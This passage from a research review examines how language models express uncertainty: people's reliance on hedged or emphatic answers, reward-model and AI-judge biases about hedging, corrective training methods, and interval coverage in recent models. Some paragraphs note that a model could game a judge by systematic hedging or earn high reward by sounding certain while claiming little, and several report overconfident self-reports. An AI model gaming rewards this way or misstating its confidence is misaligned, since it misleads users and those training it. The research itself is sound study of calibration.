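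Sah and colleagues found that human advisers similarly lost much more credibility by overstating their confidence than by understating it. In Zhou's game, however, the loss of trust also hurt the user. Participants in the overconfident condition relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, although these were always wrong. If that rate held in the later rounds and half of the answers were still correct, they must have rejected nearly a fifth of the correct emphatic answers. Immediate feedback had made them more sceptical, and 30 rounds of good performance did not fully restore their trust.

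Under the game's scoring, a participant who didn't know the capitals should have relied on every emphatic answer. Only 66% of these answers were correct, but relying on one still earned about a third of a point on average, while looking up the answer earned nothing. Early on, participants relied on 81% of them. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance because it exceeded the share that were correct, but it was arguably too cautious for the game. The same behaviour would have been too trusting if a wrong answer had lost many more points than a right one gained.

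Every group in the game received feedback, so the results can't show how people would have behaved if the feedback had come late or never. The groups were also small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't paying attention. This may also have removed some of the people the overconfident answers had confused most.

Hedges are useful only if the model puts them in the right places. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), the experimenters added hedges to only the messages in which an AI partner was wrong, and people's acceptance of the messages fell from 59% to 34%. When the AI placed the hedges according to its own uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged messages were correct. The misplaced hedges made people doubt correct messages, and people were no better at telling correct messages from wrong ones than they had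 been without hedges.

A model's tone is also a poor guide to its internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) found only a weak correlation between that certainty and how assertive the model's explanations sounded to people.

Signs of uncertainty can even make people follow an AI more. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on AI-assisted decisions. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. A single indication of uncertainty for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final decisions. The increase in agreement resembles Gaertig and Simmons's finding that an interval makes people more willing to adopt advice, and is another reason not to assume that people dislike every expression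 of doubt.

### Confident answers in other languages

Most of this research used English, but the same degree of doubt can sound different in another language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people each for French, German and Japanese. Each participant answered 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in the other language. As in Zhou's first experiment, they saw only the beginning of the AI's reply and decided whether to rely on it.

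Participants relied on emphatic replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The English figure is well below the nearly 90% that Zhou and colleagues found, so reliance depends on the phrases or participants as well as the language. Participants also relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that hedges are so common in Japanese that listeners discount them.

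Language models hedge more in Japanese, but this may not protect their users. The researchers estimated reliance on wrong emphatic answers by multiplying the rate at which people relied on emphatic answers by the rate at which a model's emphatic answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the result was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The estimate combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from trivia, and it assumes that people can't tell a wrong emphatic answer from a right one.

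In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked speakers of seven languages how likely an AI model seemed to think its answer was correct. Japanese speakers gave lower probabilities for highly confident phrases than the other speakers did. Yet in the reliance experiment, Japanese speakers relied on emphatic replies more than any other group. The two experiments used different phrases and questions, and a person may rely on an answer without believing that the model is very sure. A hedge penalty measured from English ratings may therefore not hold in other languages.

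Even within English, people don't always trust the most confident answer most. Rathi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, who found that a medium level of stated uncertainty increased trust in a language model.

### AI judges that favour hedges

Some training ratings come from AI models, which don't necessarily penalize hedges the way people do. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which OpenAI's GPT-4V had rated answers to questions about images. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges and the rejected ones 1,794, a ratio of 1.48.

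The difference looks smaller when measured by the share of answers with at least one hedge, which was about 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones. Most of the extra hedges must therefore have come from answers that used several. The count also included words such as "suggesting" and "indicating", which often introduce an inference from the image and don't always express doubt. GPT-4V may have favoured answers that interpreted the image more fully.

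Liang and colleagues tested whether hedged answers were better by relabelling answers from the same collection with a different method, which scores how much of an answer's content also appears in a model's internal representation of the image. Answers preferred under this method contained only 1.02 times as many hedges as rejected ones. If the score is a good measure of accuracy, this suggests that the larger difference arose because the AI judge favoured hedging, not because hedged answers matched the images better.

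The AI judges' preference for hedging carried over into LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model. After preference training on the judges' labels, it used 2.3 times as many hedges across three tests. On one of them, the share of its answers with at least one hedge rose from 11% to 55%. These are raw counts, so longer answers could account for part of the increase.

Liang and colleagues also had three AI judges score 96 answers before and after a style change meant to leave the claims intact. All three scored the new versions higher. But the changes included a stock opening phrase and a filler sentence as well as hedges, so the test does not isolate the effect of hedging.

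Differences in the task may explain why AI judges reward hedges that people slightly penalize. An AI judge checking an answer for objects that aren't in the image may penalize "there appears to be a dog" less than "there is a dog". Arena users want an answer, and a hedge makes it less useful. They can also lose patience with cautious wording, while an AI judge applies the standard set by its instructions and training. These explanations are untested, because no experiment has yet compared how people and AI judges rate the same answers with and without hedges.

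AI judges do share some human tastes. In another dataset that Findeis and colleagues analysed, human experts, other human raters and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. They favoured broadly the same traits, such as length and formatting, but the AI's preferences were the strongest and the experts' the weakest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI may follow simpler rules. A developer who replaces human raters with an AI judge could therefore strengthen some human biases and reverse others.

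An AI judge's leniency could also affect the estimates from Arena, because Fradkin and colleagues used one to score accuracy. If the judge scored hedged answers as more accurate than they were, the analysis would compare them with plain answers that were more accurate. Part of the small penalty for hedged answers could then reflect their lower accuracy.

### Ratings of numerical ranges

None of these experiments shows whether raters would prefer "140 to 150 hours" to "80 to 240 hours". A brief search found no study in which raters of AI answers choose between numerical ranges of different widths. The results on hedges can't answer this question, because people who dislike "I'm not sure" may accept a range, as Gaertig and Simmons found with human advisers.

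The experiment by Terranova and colleagues is the closest in form because its participants gave lower and upper bounds for the confidence a phrase conveyed. For English phrases, the bounds averaged 39% and 61%. These ranges show how people interpreted hedges, but nobody judged whether a narrower range would have made a better answer.

Researchers might be able to run a first test on existing data by searching the Arena votes for pairs in which both answers give a range for the same quantity, then adding the relative width of the ranges to a model like Fradkin and colleagues'. Such pairs may be too rare, and the answers would differ in other ways, so a controlled experiment would be more convincing. Arena users also rate answers immediately, so their votes could not show whether timing matters.

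## Tests of reward models for bias against uncertainty

Ratings from people rarely show how much hedging lowers an answer's score, because hedged answers tend to differ from plain ones in other ways too. Reward models are easier to test. A researcher can have a reward model score two versions of an answer to the same question that differ only in how certain they sound. Any difference in score must then come from the difference in expressed certainty.

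Some researchers report the average difference in scores, which shows how strong a bias is, while others count how often one version scores higher, which shows only how consistent it is. A reward model that had learned exactly the small hedging penalty in the Arena votes, a score difference of 0.10, would score the plain version higher every time but predict that only 52.5% of users would choose it.

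### A large gap between short phrases

Zhou and colleagues ran an early test on the open reward model whose training data they had searched for hedges. They gave it questions about the capitals of various countries, with replies built from 30 phrases that language models often use. The model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain statements' lead of 5.89 over hedged ones means 99.7% of raters would choose the plain statement. In the rating data, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones, which corresponds to a lead of at most 0.2. By this comparison, the penalty for hedging was about thirty times as large in the model's scores as in the raters' choices.

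The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of training. The raters had compared whole answers, whereas Zhou and colleagues describe the scored replies as opening phrases such as "I think it's", apparently without a city, so the phrase must largely determine the score. People also react strongly to bare phrases. In the reliance experiment, participants relied on about 90% of plain openings and 10% of hedged ones, a difference of 4.4 on the same logarithmic scale. But they relied on emphatic openings as often as plain ones, while the reward model scored emphatic phrases far lower, so its scores don't match that measure of human opinion either.

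In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) later tested the same model on complete answers. It scored the plain version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the question set. If a lead of nearly six points had carried over to complete answers, the plain version should have scored higher almost every time. The phrases and questions were different, but the result suggests that much of the original gap came from scoring fragments.

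### Identical answers with different confidence scores

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added confidence scores, rather than hedges, to answers from RewardBench, a public collection of questions that each come with a better and a worse answer. They put an instruction before the question to give a confidence score from 0 to 10. They then added the word "Confidence" and a random whole number, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the end of an answer.

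When two answers differed only in their stated confidence, the reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher score, for worse answers as well as better ones. When the researchers attached low confidence numbers to the better answers and high numbers to the worse ones, the models ranked the worse answer first much more often than they had without any numbers.

A high confidence score is appropriate for a good answer, so only the results for the worse answers clearly count as an error. The reward models still favoured high scores without the instruction, but less strongly. Some questions asked for advice, such as how to clean a car thoroughly, and even a person might find it strange if a reasonable guide ended with a confidence of 2.

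### Two corrections to the training reward

Leng and colleagues then tried two ways of removing this bias from preference training, PPO-M and PPO-C. Both are named after PPO, the algorithm that adjusts the language model in the last step of RLHF.

PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers made four versions of each answer pair, with a high and a low number on both the better answer b and the worse answer w. They then continued training the reward model to minimize

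$$-\log\sigma\big(r(b,\text{high})-r(b,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(w,\text{low})-r(w,\text{high})\big)$$

where r is the score and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. This raises the score for high confidence on better answers and for low confidence on worse ones. The method needs no answer key, but it assumes that the answer labelled as better deserves confidence. If raters had preferred a persuasive error, PPO-M would teach the reward model to favour confidence in that error.

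PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score r₀ for the rest, and calculates the final reward as

$$r = r_0 + 2\,(r_0-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose an answer scores one point above average. It gains a point if the stated confidence was 10, loses a point if it was 0, and keeps its score if it was 5. For an answer one point below average, the gains and losses are reversed.

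This formula discourages confident bad answers but does not reward honest probabilities. The adjustment is linear in s, so a language model maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of 10 when its expected score is even slightly above average and 0 when it is below average. A proper scoring rule would instead favour stating 7 when the answer has a 70% chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a 2025 paper, adds such a rule to the training reward.

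The table shows the calibration error of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. For the column "With confidence requests", a quarter of the simpler training prompts asked for a confidence score, and the uncorrected reward model scored the results.

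| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | With confidence requests | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.1 | 88.4 | 89.5 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science exams | 9.3 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense | 20.8 | 17.3 | 22.2 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 46.1 | 42.5 | 54.8 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 50.5 | 50.8 | 49.7 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge | 43.1 | 40.8 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

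Llama's calibration error fell on four of the six tests after ordinary RLHF, although Leng and colleagues describe a general decline in calibration. The error of a second model, Mistral 7B, rose on five of the six, but by less than two points each time. When the training asked for confidence scores and used the biased reward model to judge them, Llama's error was higher than under ordinary RLHF on five of the six tests. This is fairly direct evidence that a reward model's bias toward high confidence scores can make a language model overconfident.

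Compared with ordinary RLHF, both corrections reduced Llama's error on every test and changed its accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. But the model was still very overconfident on hard questions. After PPO-C, it solved about 10% of the mathematics problems, so its error of 80 points implies that it stated about 90% confidence on average.

The corrections also did little to help the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Leng and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the six tests, the figure was about 55% after ordinary RLHF, 56% after PPO-M and 54% after PPO-C. On the questions about misconceptions, the model's most common confidence score moved from 10 to 9 after PPO-M. Similarly, a programmer who doubled every range would cover more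 outcomes without getting better at judging which tasks were uncertain.

A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimization worked better. It raised this figure from about 55% to 61% for Mistral 7B and cut the calibration error on common-sense questions from 17.7 to 5.1 points.

When the researchers strengthened the correction by raising the multiplier in PPO-C from 0.5 to 2, the error on professional knowledge fell from 42.9 to 33.2 points, but the score on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, also fell slightly, from 14.7 to 13.7.

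### Right and wrong answers with and without doubt

A reward model should not simply favour doubt, since a right answer is more useful without it. Fein and colleagues set out the order in which an unbiased reward model should place four answers, provided that it is capable of answering the question:

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

C stands for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and U for an expression of uncertainty. For the capital of Australia, "The answer is Canberra" should score highest, followed by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra". The same hedged sentence with Sydney should come third, and "The answer is Sydney" should come last.

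The researchers tested five open reward models on multiple-choice questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Four were at or near the top of a public ranking, and the fifth was an older model that Zhou and colleagues had used. The table gives averages over four sets of questions, before and after a correction. Its last two columns show how many percentage points less often a correct answer outscored an unhedged wrong one when the correct answer was hedged.

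| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer, before | After | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 60% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 64% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 60% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 70% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 34% | 46% | 9.4 | −3.6 |

Before the correction, every model on average scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer, though the hedged one should have scored higher. The only exception on any individual set of questions was AllenAI's model, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on a set with especially plausible wrong options.

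The accuracy figures are a better guide to the size of the penalty, because a hedge changes the ranking only if its penalty outweighs the difference in score between a right and a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average. On mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. In the Arena votes, accuracy mattered far more than hedging, so these reward models seem to penalize doubt more heavily than users do. The comparison is loose, because a reward model that scores right and wrong answers almost equally would change its ranking after even a small penalty.

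Length cannot explain much of the effect. The four newer models also scored padded answers lower, which reduced their accuracy by 8 to 25 points, but those answers had nearly three times as many words. The hedge added only seven words.

Part of the penalty for hedging could be justified, because a hedge is some evidence of an error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for their other answers. A reward model scores each answer separately, without access to the plain version that makes the same claim. If it can't determine whether the claim is correct, a lower score for the hedged version might be reasonable.

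But the penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer. Skywork-Llama-8B favoured the plain version of a correct answer about 98% of the time when it had ranked that answer above the wrong one, and 94% of the time when it had not. A model that treated hedges sensibly would have favoured the hedged version of a claim it classed as wrong. Rewarding plain statements also does little to discourage errors, because about three-quarters of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* were not hedged.

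The correction works inside the reward model. Before it gives a score, the model converts the question and answer into a long list of numbers, or vector, called h. Fein and colleagues averaged these vectors over hundreds of hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of one, is a direction p that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each vector that lies along this direction:

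$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

The model's last layer calculates the score from h′ instead of h, so the model does not need retraining. With this change, hedges caused almost no loss of accuracy, and average accuracy on a broader test, RewardBench 2, stayed at 70.1%. Skywork-Llama-8B's response to a hedge now depended, as it should, on whether it had ranked the answer correctly. It scored the plain version of a correct answer higher about 65% of the time when it had ranked the answer correctly and 39% when it had not.

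The same technique was less reliable for stated levels of confidence. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it got right. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The Llama model's preference for confidence evidently contained information about accuracy, which the correction removed along with the bias. Removing only half of the component left that model's correlation unchanged.

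### Why vague answers can still score well

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that four reward models scored the vague answer above the precise one about 61% of the time, although one might expect models biased against uncertainty to favour precise answers. The four models were from an earlier generation than most of those in the hedging tests. They ranked the answers differently from the human majority on more than half of the pairs, so they predicted human choices no better than chance.

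The questions were about research on language processing. Because the subject required expertise, the three human judges were the study's own researchers. They agreed with one another fairly well, but they knew what the study was testing. Less expert readers might have liked the vague answers more.

The researchers told a language model to make each vague answer sound comprehensive by mentioning many aspects of the topic without explaining any of them. The vague answers did not express doubt. In an example about exercise, the specific answer was that it reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer was that exercise helps with weight, supports health and improves well-being.

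Hedged and vague answers both reduce the risk of being caught in an error. "I'm not sure, but exercise may reduce visceral fat" is a specific claim with a warning that it could be wrong. "Exercise supports health" has no warning, but it is so broad that almost nothing could prove it false. A reward model that has learned to associate expressions of doubt with poor answers, and broad coverage with thorough ones, would penalize the hedge and reward the vague claim. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may have penalized vague claims less in the training data because such claims are harder to falsify, though they did not test this.

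A language model trained against such scores would score highest by sounding certain while claiming little. That would be worse for users than an honest hedge, which gives them reason to check, or a specific error, which they can at least find.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced their reward models' bias toward vague answers by training them further on 1,000 pairs in which the researchers had made the worse answer vague. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, and their disagreement with the human judges fell by about 23 points. Their overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

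Expressing uncertainty can also increase a model's reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) uses a judge to compare individual claims in image captions, and the developers feared that a model could game the judge by hedging systematically. They set a limit on ambiguous phrases based on the caption's length and cut the reward by about 10% for each extra one. Five extra phrases reduced it by 39%. The effect of hedging therefore depends on what the reward measures. A judge that looks for false claims may not penalize a hedged error, while a reward model trained on general preferences may penalize the hedge itself.

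### From phrases to numerical ranges

None of these experiments compared ranges of different widths, and their results suggest different predictions about how a reward model would score them. "80 to 240 hours" contains no phrase of doubt, so the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" may not apply to it. Like a vague answer, it is harder to prove wrong than "140 to 150 hours", but it doesn't cover more topics or sound more thorough. A reward model might favour the narrow range because it is specific, favour the wide one because it looks careful, or give both about the same score.

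The results of Leng and colleagues apply more directly to the confidence level attached to a range. A programmer can make a calibrated 50% interval overconfident by narrowing it or by calling it a 90% interval. A reward model that gives higher scores to higher stated confidence would encourage the false label even if width did not affect its scores. Training could then make a language model's intervals less calibrated without changing their bounds, and a researcher who measured only the widths would miss the change.

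Researchers could test for this bias directly, with few resources, by having open reward models score answers to questions about settled quantities, such as the lengths of rivers. The answers would be ranges with the same midpoint but different widths, with and without a confidence level. Researchers could then compare the models' rankings with the interval score. A capable, unbiased reward model should rank a narrow range that contains the true length above a wide one that also contains it, but rank the wide one above a narrow range that misses by a large margin. For forecasts, where the outcome is unavailable to the reward model, it should rank the range with the best expected interval score highest.

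Such a test would share some weaknesses with the existing ones. Adding a prefix or a random confidence number allows a clean comparison, but language models seldom write answers that differ in only that way. Fein and colleagues used a single hedging phrase, and a reward model might score a well-placed warning in the middle of a long answer differently. Their questions also had checkable answers, unlike many questions that ask for advice or a forecast.

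Most of the reward models in these tests were open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested one with 27 billion, and used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. These three models, all now dated, also chose vague answers more often than people did. The reward models that leading companies use in training are private and may have different biases.

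A biased score also does not always produce an equally biased language model, because the result depends on the starting model, the training questions and the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Fein and colleagues did not train language models against their original or corrected scores. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) located a small set of components inside language models that inflate their stated confidence, but it tested only models that had already had instruction training, so it treats that training as only a possible cause. Leng and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they trained language models on both biased and corrected rewards and then measured the models' stated confidence.

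## Measurements of confidence and interval coverage in language models

Fully trained language models give intervals that are too narrow for their nominal level. Tests on estimation puzzles, population statistics, data analysis and forecasts all show this, and one of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. It is much less certain that preference training causes the narrowness, because no published test seems to compare the width of a model's intervals before and after that training.

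### Estimation puzzles and a statistical repair

Epstein and colleagues built their test, FermiEval, from 1,000 Science Olympiad questions. One question is how many pounds of ants live on Earth if all humans together weigh about a trillion pounds. The answer is 11, meaning 10 to the 11th power, or 100 billion. Models had to give a lower and an upper power of ten at a stated confidence level. A model that answered "9 to 10" at the 99% level would be penalized 1 point for the interval's width and 200 points for missing the answer by one power of ten.

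The models' 99% intervals covered only about 65% of the answers, so the researchers corrected them with conformal prediction, a method that widens intervals according to past misses. They used half of the questions to measure how far each answer fell outside the model's interval, recording a negative distance if the answer was inside. For 99% intervals, the method takes the 496th smallest of the 500 distances and moves both bounds of every new interval outward by that amount. If the new questions resemble the old ones, at least 99% of the widened intervals should contain the answer, however poor the original intervals were.

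The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini. Lower interval scores are better.

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated intervals | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The adjustment restored coverage to about 99% and cut the score of GPT-4o-mini's 99% intervals by 54%. Averaged over three models, the score fell by 59% at the 99% level and 25% at the 90% level.

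The adjusted 99% intervals are reliable but probably too wide to be useful. The average interval must be more than 50 powers of ten wide unless penalties make up at least half of the final score of 109. Since only 1% of answers fall outside the intervals, those answers would have to miss by about 27 powers of ten on average for penalties to reach that share. The adjustment widens every interval by the same amount, so a few very large misses on questions with enormous answers also widen the interval for the question about pennies in Pennsylvania.

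A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. For the token-probability results in the table, Epstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for a single whole number instead of a range, then built an interval from the numbers it assigned the highest probabilities. These intervals covered 85% to 90% of the answers, so the model's internal probabilities were spread more widely than the ranges it wrote. We would expect this if training had led the model to report narrower ranges than its probabilities support. But the method also tends to produce wide intervals, because it adds whole powers of ten until their total probability passes the target and then includes everything in between.

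The researchers' explanation, the perception tunnel, assumes that each reply reflects a different, random part of the model's full distribution. They prove that, under this assumption, a user could recover an honest 90% interval by asking the same question many times and taking the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds. A model that had learned to give narrow ranges because listeners prefer them might give nearly the same range each time. Repeating the question could therefore help distinguish the two explanations, but the researchers did not run this test.

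### Population statistics

Newer models did even worse in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026), which asked eleven of them 400 questions about health, personality and jobs, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure between 9% and 44% of the time. Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 covering 42.6% and Claude Haiku 4.5 covering 9.5%.

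The wording may partly explain such low coverage. The question about Germans asks for the percentage and "a 95% confidence interval". A model could interpret this as a survey's margin of error, which is small when hundreds of people have answered, rather than its own uncertainty about the figure. Some estimates were also so far off that modestly wider intervals would still have missed the true value. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the true median was 40.3%.

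Hobor and colleagues also corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, but they multiplied each interval's width instead of adding a fixed amount. This brought coverage close to 95% in most cases and kept the intervals wider where the model's original ones were wider.

### Forecasts of news events

Forecasts are closest to the situation in Yaniv and Foster's timing argument, because nobody can check them when the model answers. For *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) used news articles to generate 1,000 numerical questions whose outcomes became known between September 2025 and January 2026. They chose models whose training data ended before September 2025 and let them search about 320,000 earlier articles.

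None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage with its 90% intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%, while DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage at 61.5%. Newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally had higher coverage than their predecessors. Coverage was above 80% for most models when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was over 100,000.

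Coverage may be even lower for genuine forecasts, because the answers to some questions were already public. One question asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, and they had agreed in 2024 on $300 billion.

Qin and Andriushchenko also asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. The models widened their ranges as the level rose, but not enough to keep the shortfall in coverage from growing. This is evidence against the idea that the models have calibrated beliefs and are responding only to a partial penalty for misses. If a partial penalty had reduced the coverage of 90% intervals to 75%, the same penalty would reduce the coverage of 80% intervals to 50% and of 95% intervals to 87.5%. The shortfall would then shrink from 30 points at the 80% level to 7.5 at the 95% level.

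When the researchers did not name a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6% to 67.0%. People seldom name a level when they ask for a range in ordinary conversation, so they probably get these narrower ranges. The models at least adjusted their ranges to the stated level, unlike Yaniv and Foster's students.

All the models tended to give relatively wider ranges when their estimates were further off. Some of this pattern may come from the calculation, because the researchers divided both the width and the error by the true value. If a model's estimate is in the thousands and the true value is 3, both ratios will be huge.

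Being able to analyse data does not fix poor interval coverage. In *CausalDS* (2026), AI agents estimated the effect of one variable on another from datasets, and every model did worst on intervals. GPT-6 Astra's nominal 95% intervals covered the true effect 46% of the time, though the exact figure is uncertain because each run included only 7 or 34 such tasks, depending on the exam. Its intervals were only somewhat too narrow, which shows that a moderate error in width can greatly reduce coverage.

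### A probability instead of a range

Models can also state how likely a single answer is to be right, which is called verbalized confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were 88% confident on average across several question sets but were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident when the range was fixed and wide, with any answer within 20 years of the truth counted as right. In that case, their average confidence was 80.5%, and they were right 92.0% of the time.

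Calibration has mostly improved in newer versions of language models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 16.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4 to 9.6 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 19.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 8.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus got slightly worse between versions 4.1 and 4.5, then improved to 6.9 in version 4.6. A human tester still had the smallest gap.

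Recent models also differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares answers that models gave with a confidence of at least 90 out of 100. On the easier version of the test, GPT-5.6 averaged a confidence of 98.5 on these answers and was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 averaged 94.5 and was right 94.8% of the time. Across six companies' models, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence above 80. This figure does not measure calibration, because a perfectly calibrated model that was 95% sure of every answer would give all its wrong answers with a confidence above 80.

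The newest models can even be underconfident. In *EarthRecord* (2026), AI agents used four decades of satellite images to answer questions about changes in land use. The table compares their average stated confidence with their accuracy, separately for questions that required calculation and questions that required mapping.

| Model | Confidence, calculation | Right, calculation | Confidence, mapping | Right, mapping |
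|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94.2% | 63% | 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 94.9% | 82% | 87.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78% | 79.2% | 55% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% | 91% | 66.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 understated its accuracy by 23 points on calculations, while Gemini 3 Flash overstated its accuracy by 25 points on mapping. The Opus 5.5 result suggests that preference training does not always make models overconfident. However, developers may have corrected the bias in a later stage of training, and they publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell.

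GPT-6 Astra was slightly underconfident here, but its 95% intervals in *CausalDS* covered fewer than half of the true effects. The tasks were very different, but the contrast resembles the one Jørgensen found between software professionals who judged fixed ranges and those who set their own. A developer who checks only a model's verbalized confidence could therefore miss a serious problem with its intervals.

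### Before and after post-training

Post-training is all the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference training and often by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A model without post-training is called a base model.

Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with RLHF. When asked to show how certain they were, the first two used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the RLHF version did the reverse. Llama 2 also shifted toward emphatic phrases between its base and chat versions, although the smallest chat model still used more hedges.

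The GPT-3 comparison is useful because the change appeared only in the version with RLHF, but OpenAI may have changed other things between the three released models. The later model's more emphatic phrases would also be appropriate if it was right more often. But across nine models available in 2023, 47% of emphatic answers and 68% of hedged answers were wrong, so the models used emphatic phrases too freely.

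The best-known comparison of a language model's calibration before and after post-training is in OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). Before post-training, the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice answers differed from its accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Afterwards, the gap was about seven points. These were token probabilities, which users normally don't see, and the comparison covered post-training as a whole.

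In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) report the closest test of numerical forecasts. They gave base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 the early case counts from simulated epidemics, in which cases grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the trend. The models forecast the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of future cases. The researchers then used a proper scoring rule to measure the error of the whole distribution.

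Post-training made the long-range forecasts worse. It increased the error at least tenfold for 63% of the epidemics in the 405-billion-parameter model and 41% in the 70-billion-parameter model. It did not worsen forecasts in this way when the numbers grew linearly.

These forecasts failed because the models were too sure that the trend would continue, not because their ranges were too narrow. Across the many models that Merrill and colleagues tested, more capable ones raised their 90th percentile to follow the exponential growth but left their 10th percentile about where it was, which widened the range. A researcher who measured only the width would have mistaken them for cautious forecasters.

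### What changes at each training stage

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked models to produce random answers with given probabilities. When they told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, it answered A in all 200 attempts. They measured the error as the share of probability placed on the wrong answers, which is 0.30 here.

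The average error of OLMo-2, an open model, was 0.236 in the base version. It rose to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training (direct preference optimization), and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Preference training accounts for about 44% of the total increase, and supervised fine-tuning for about 41%.

This kind of narrowing evidently does not require preference training. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral 7B, whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Further training on text without instructions did not increase the error in Qwen2.5, so the cause is not simply more training.

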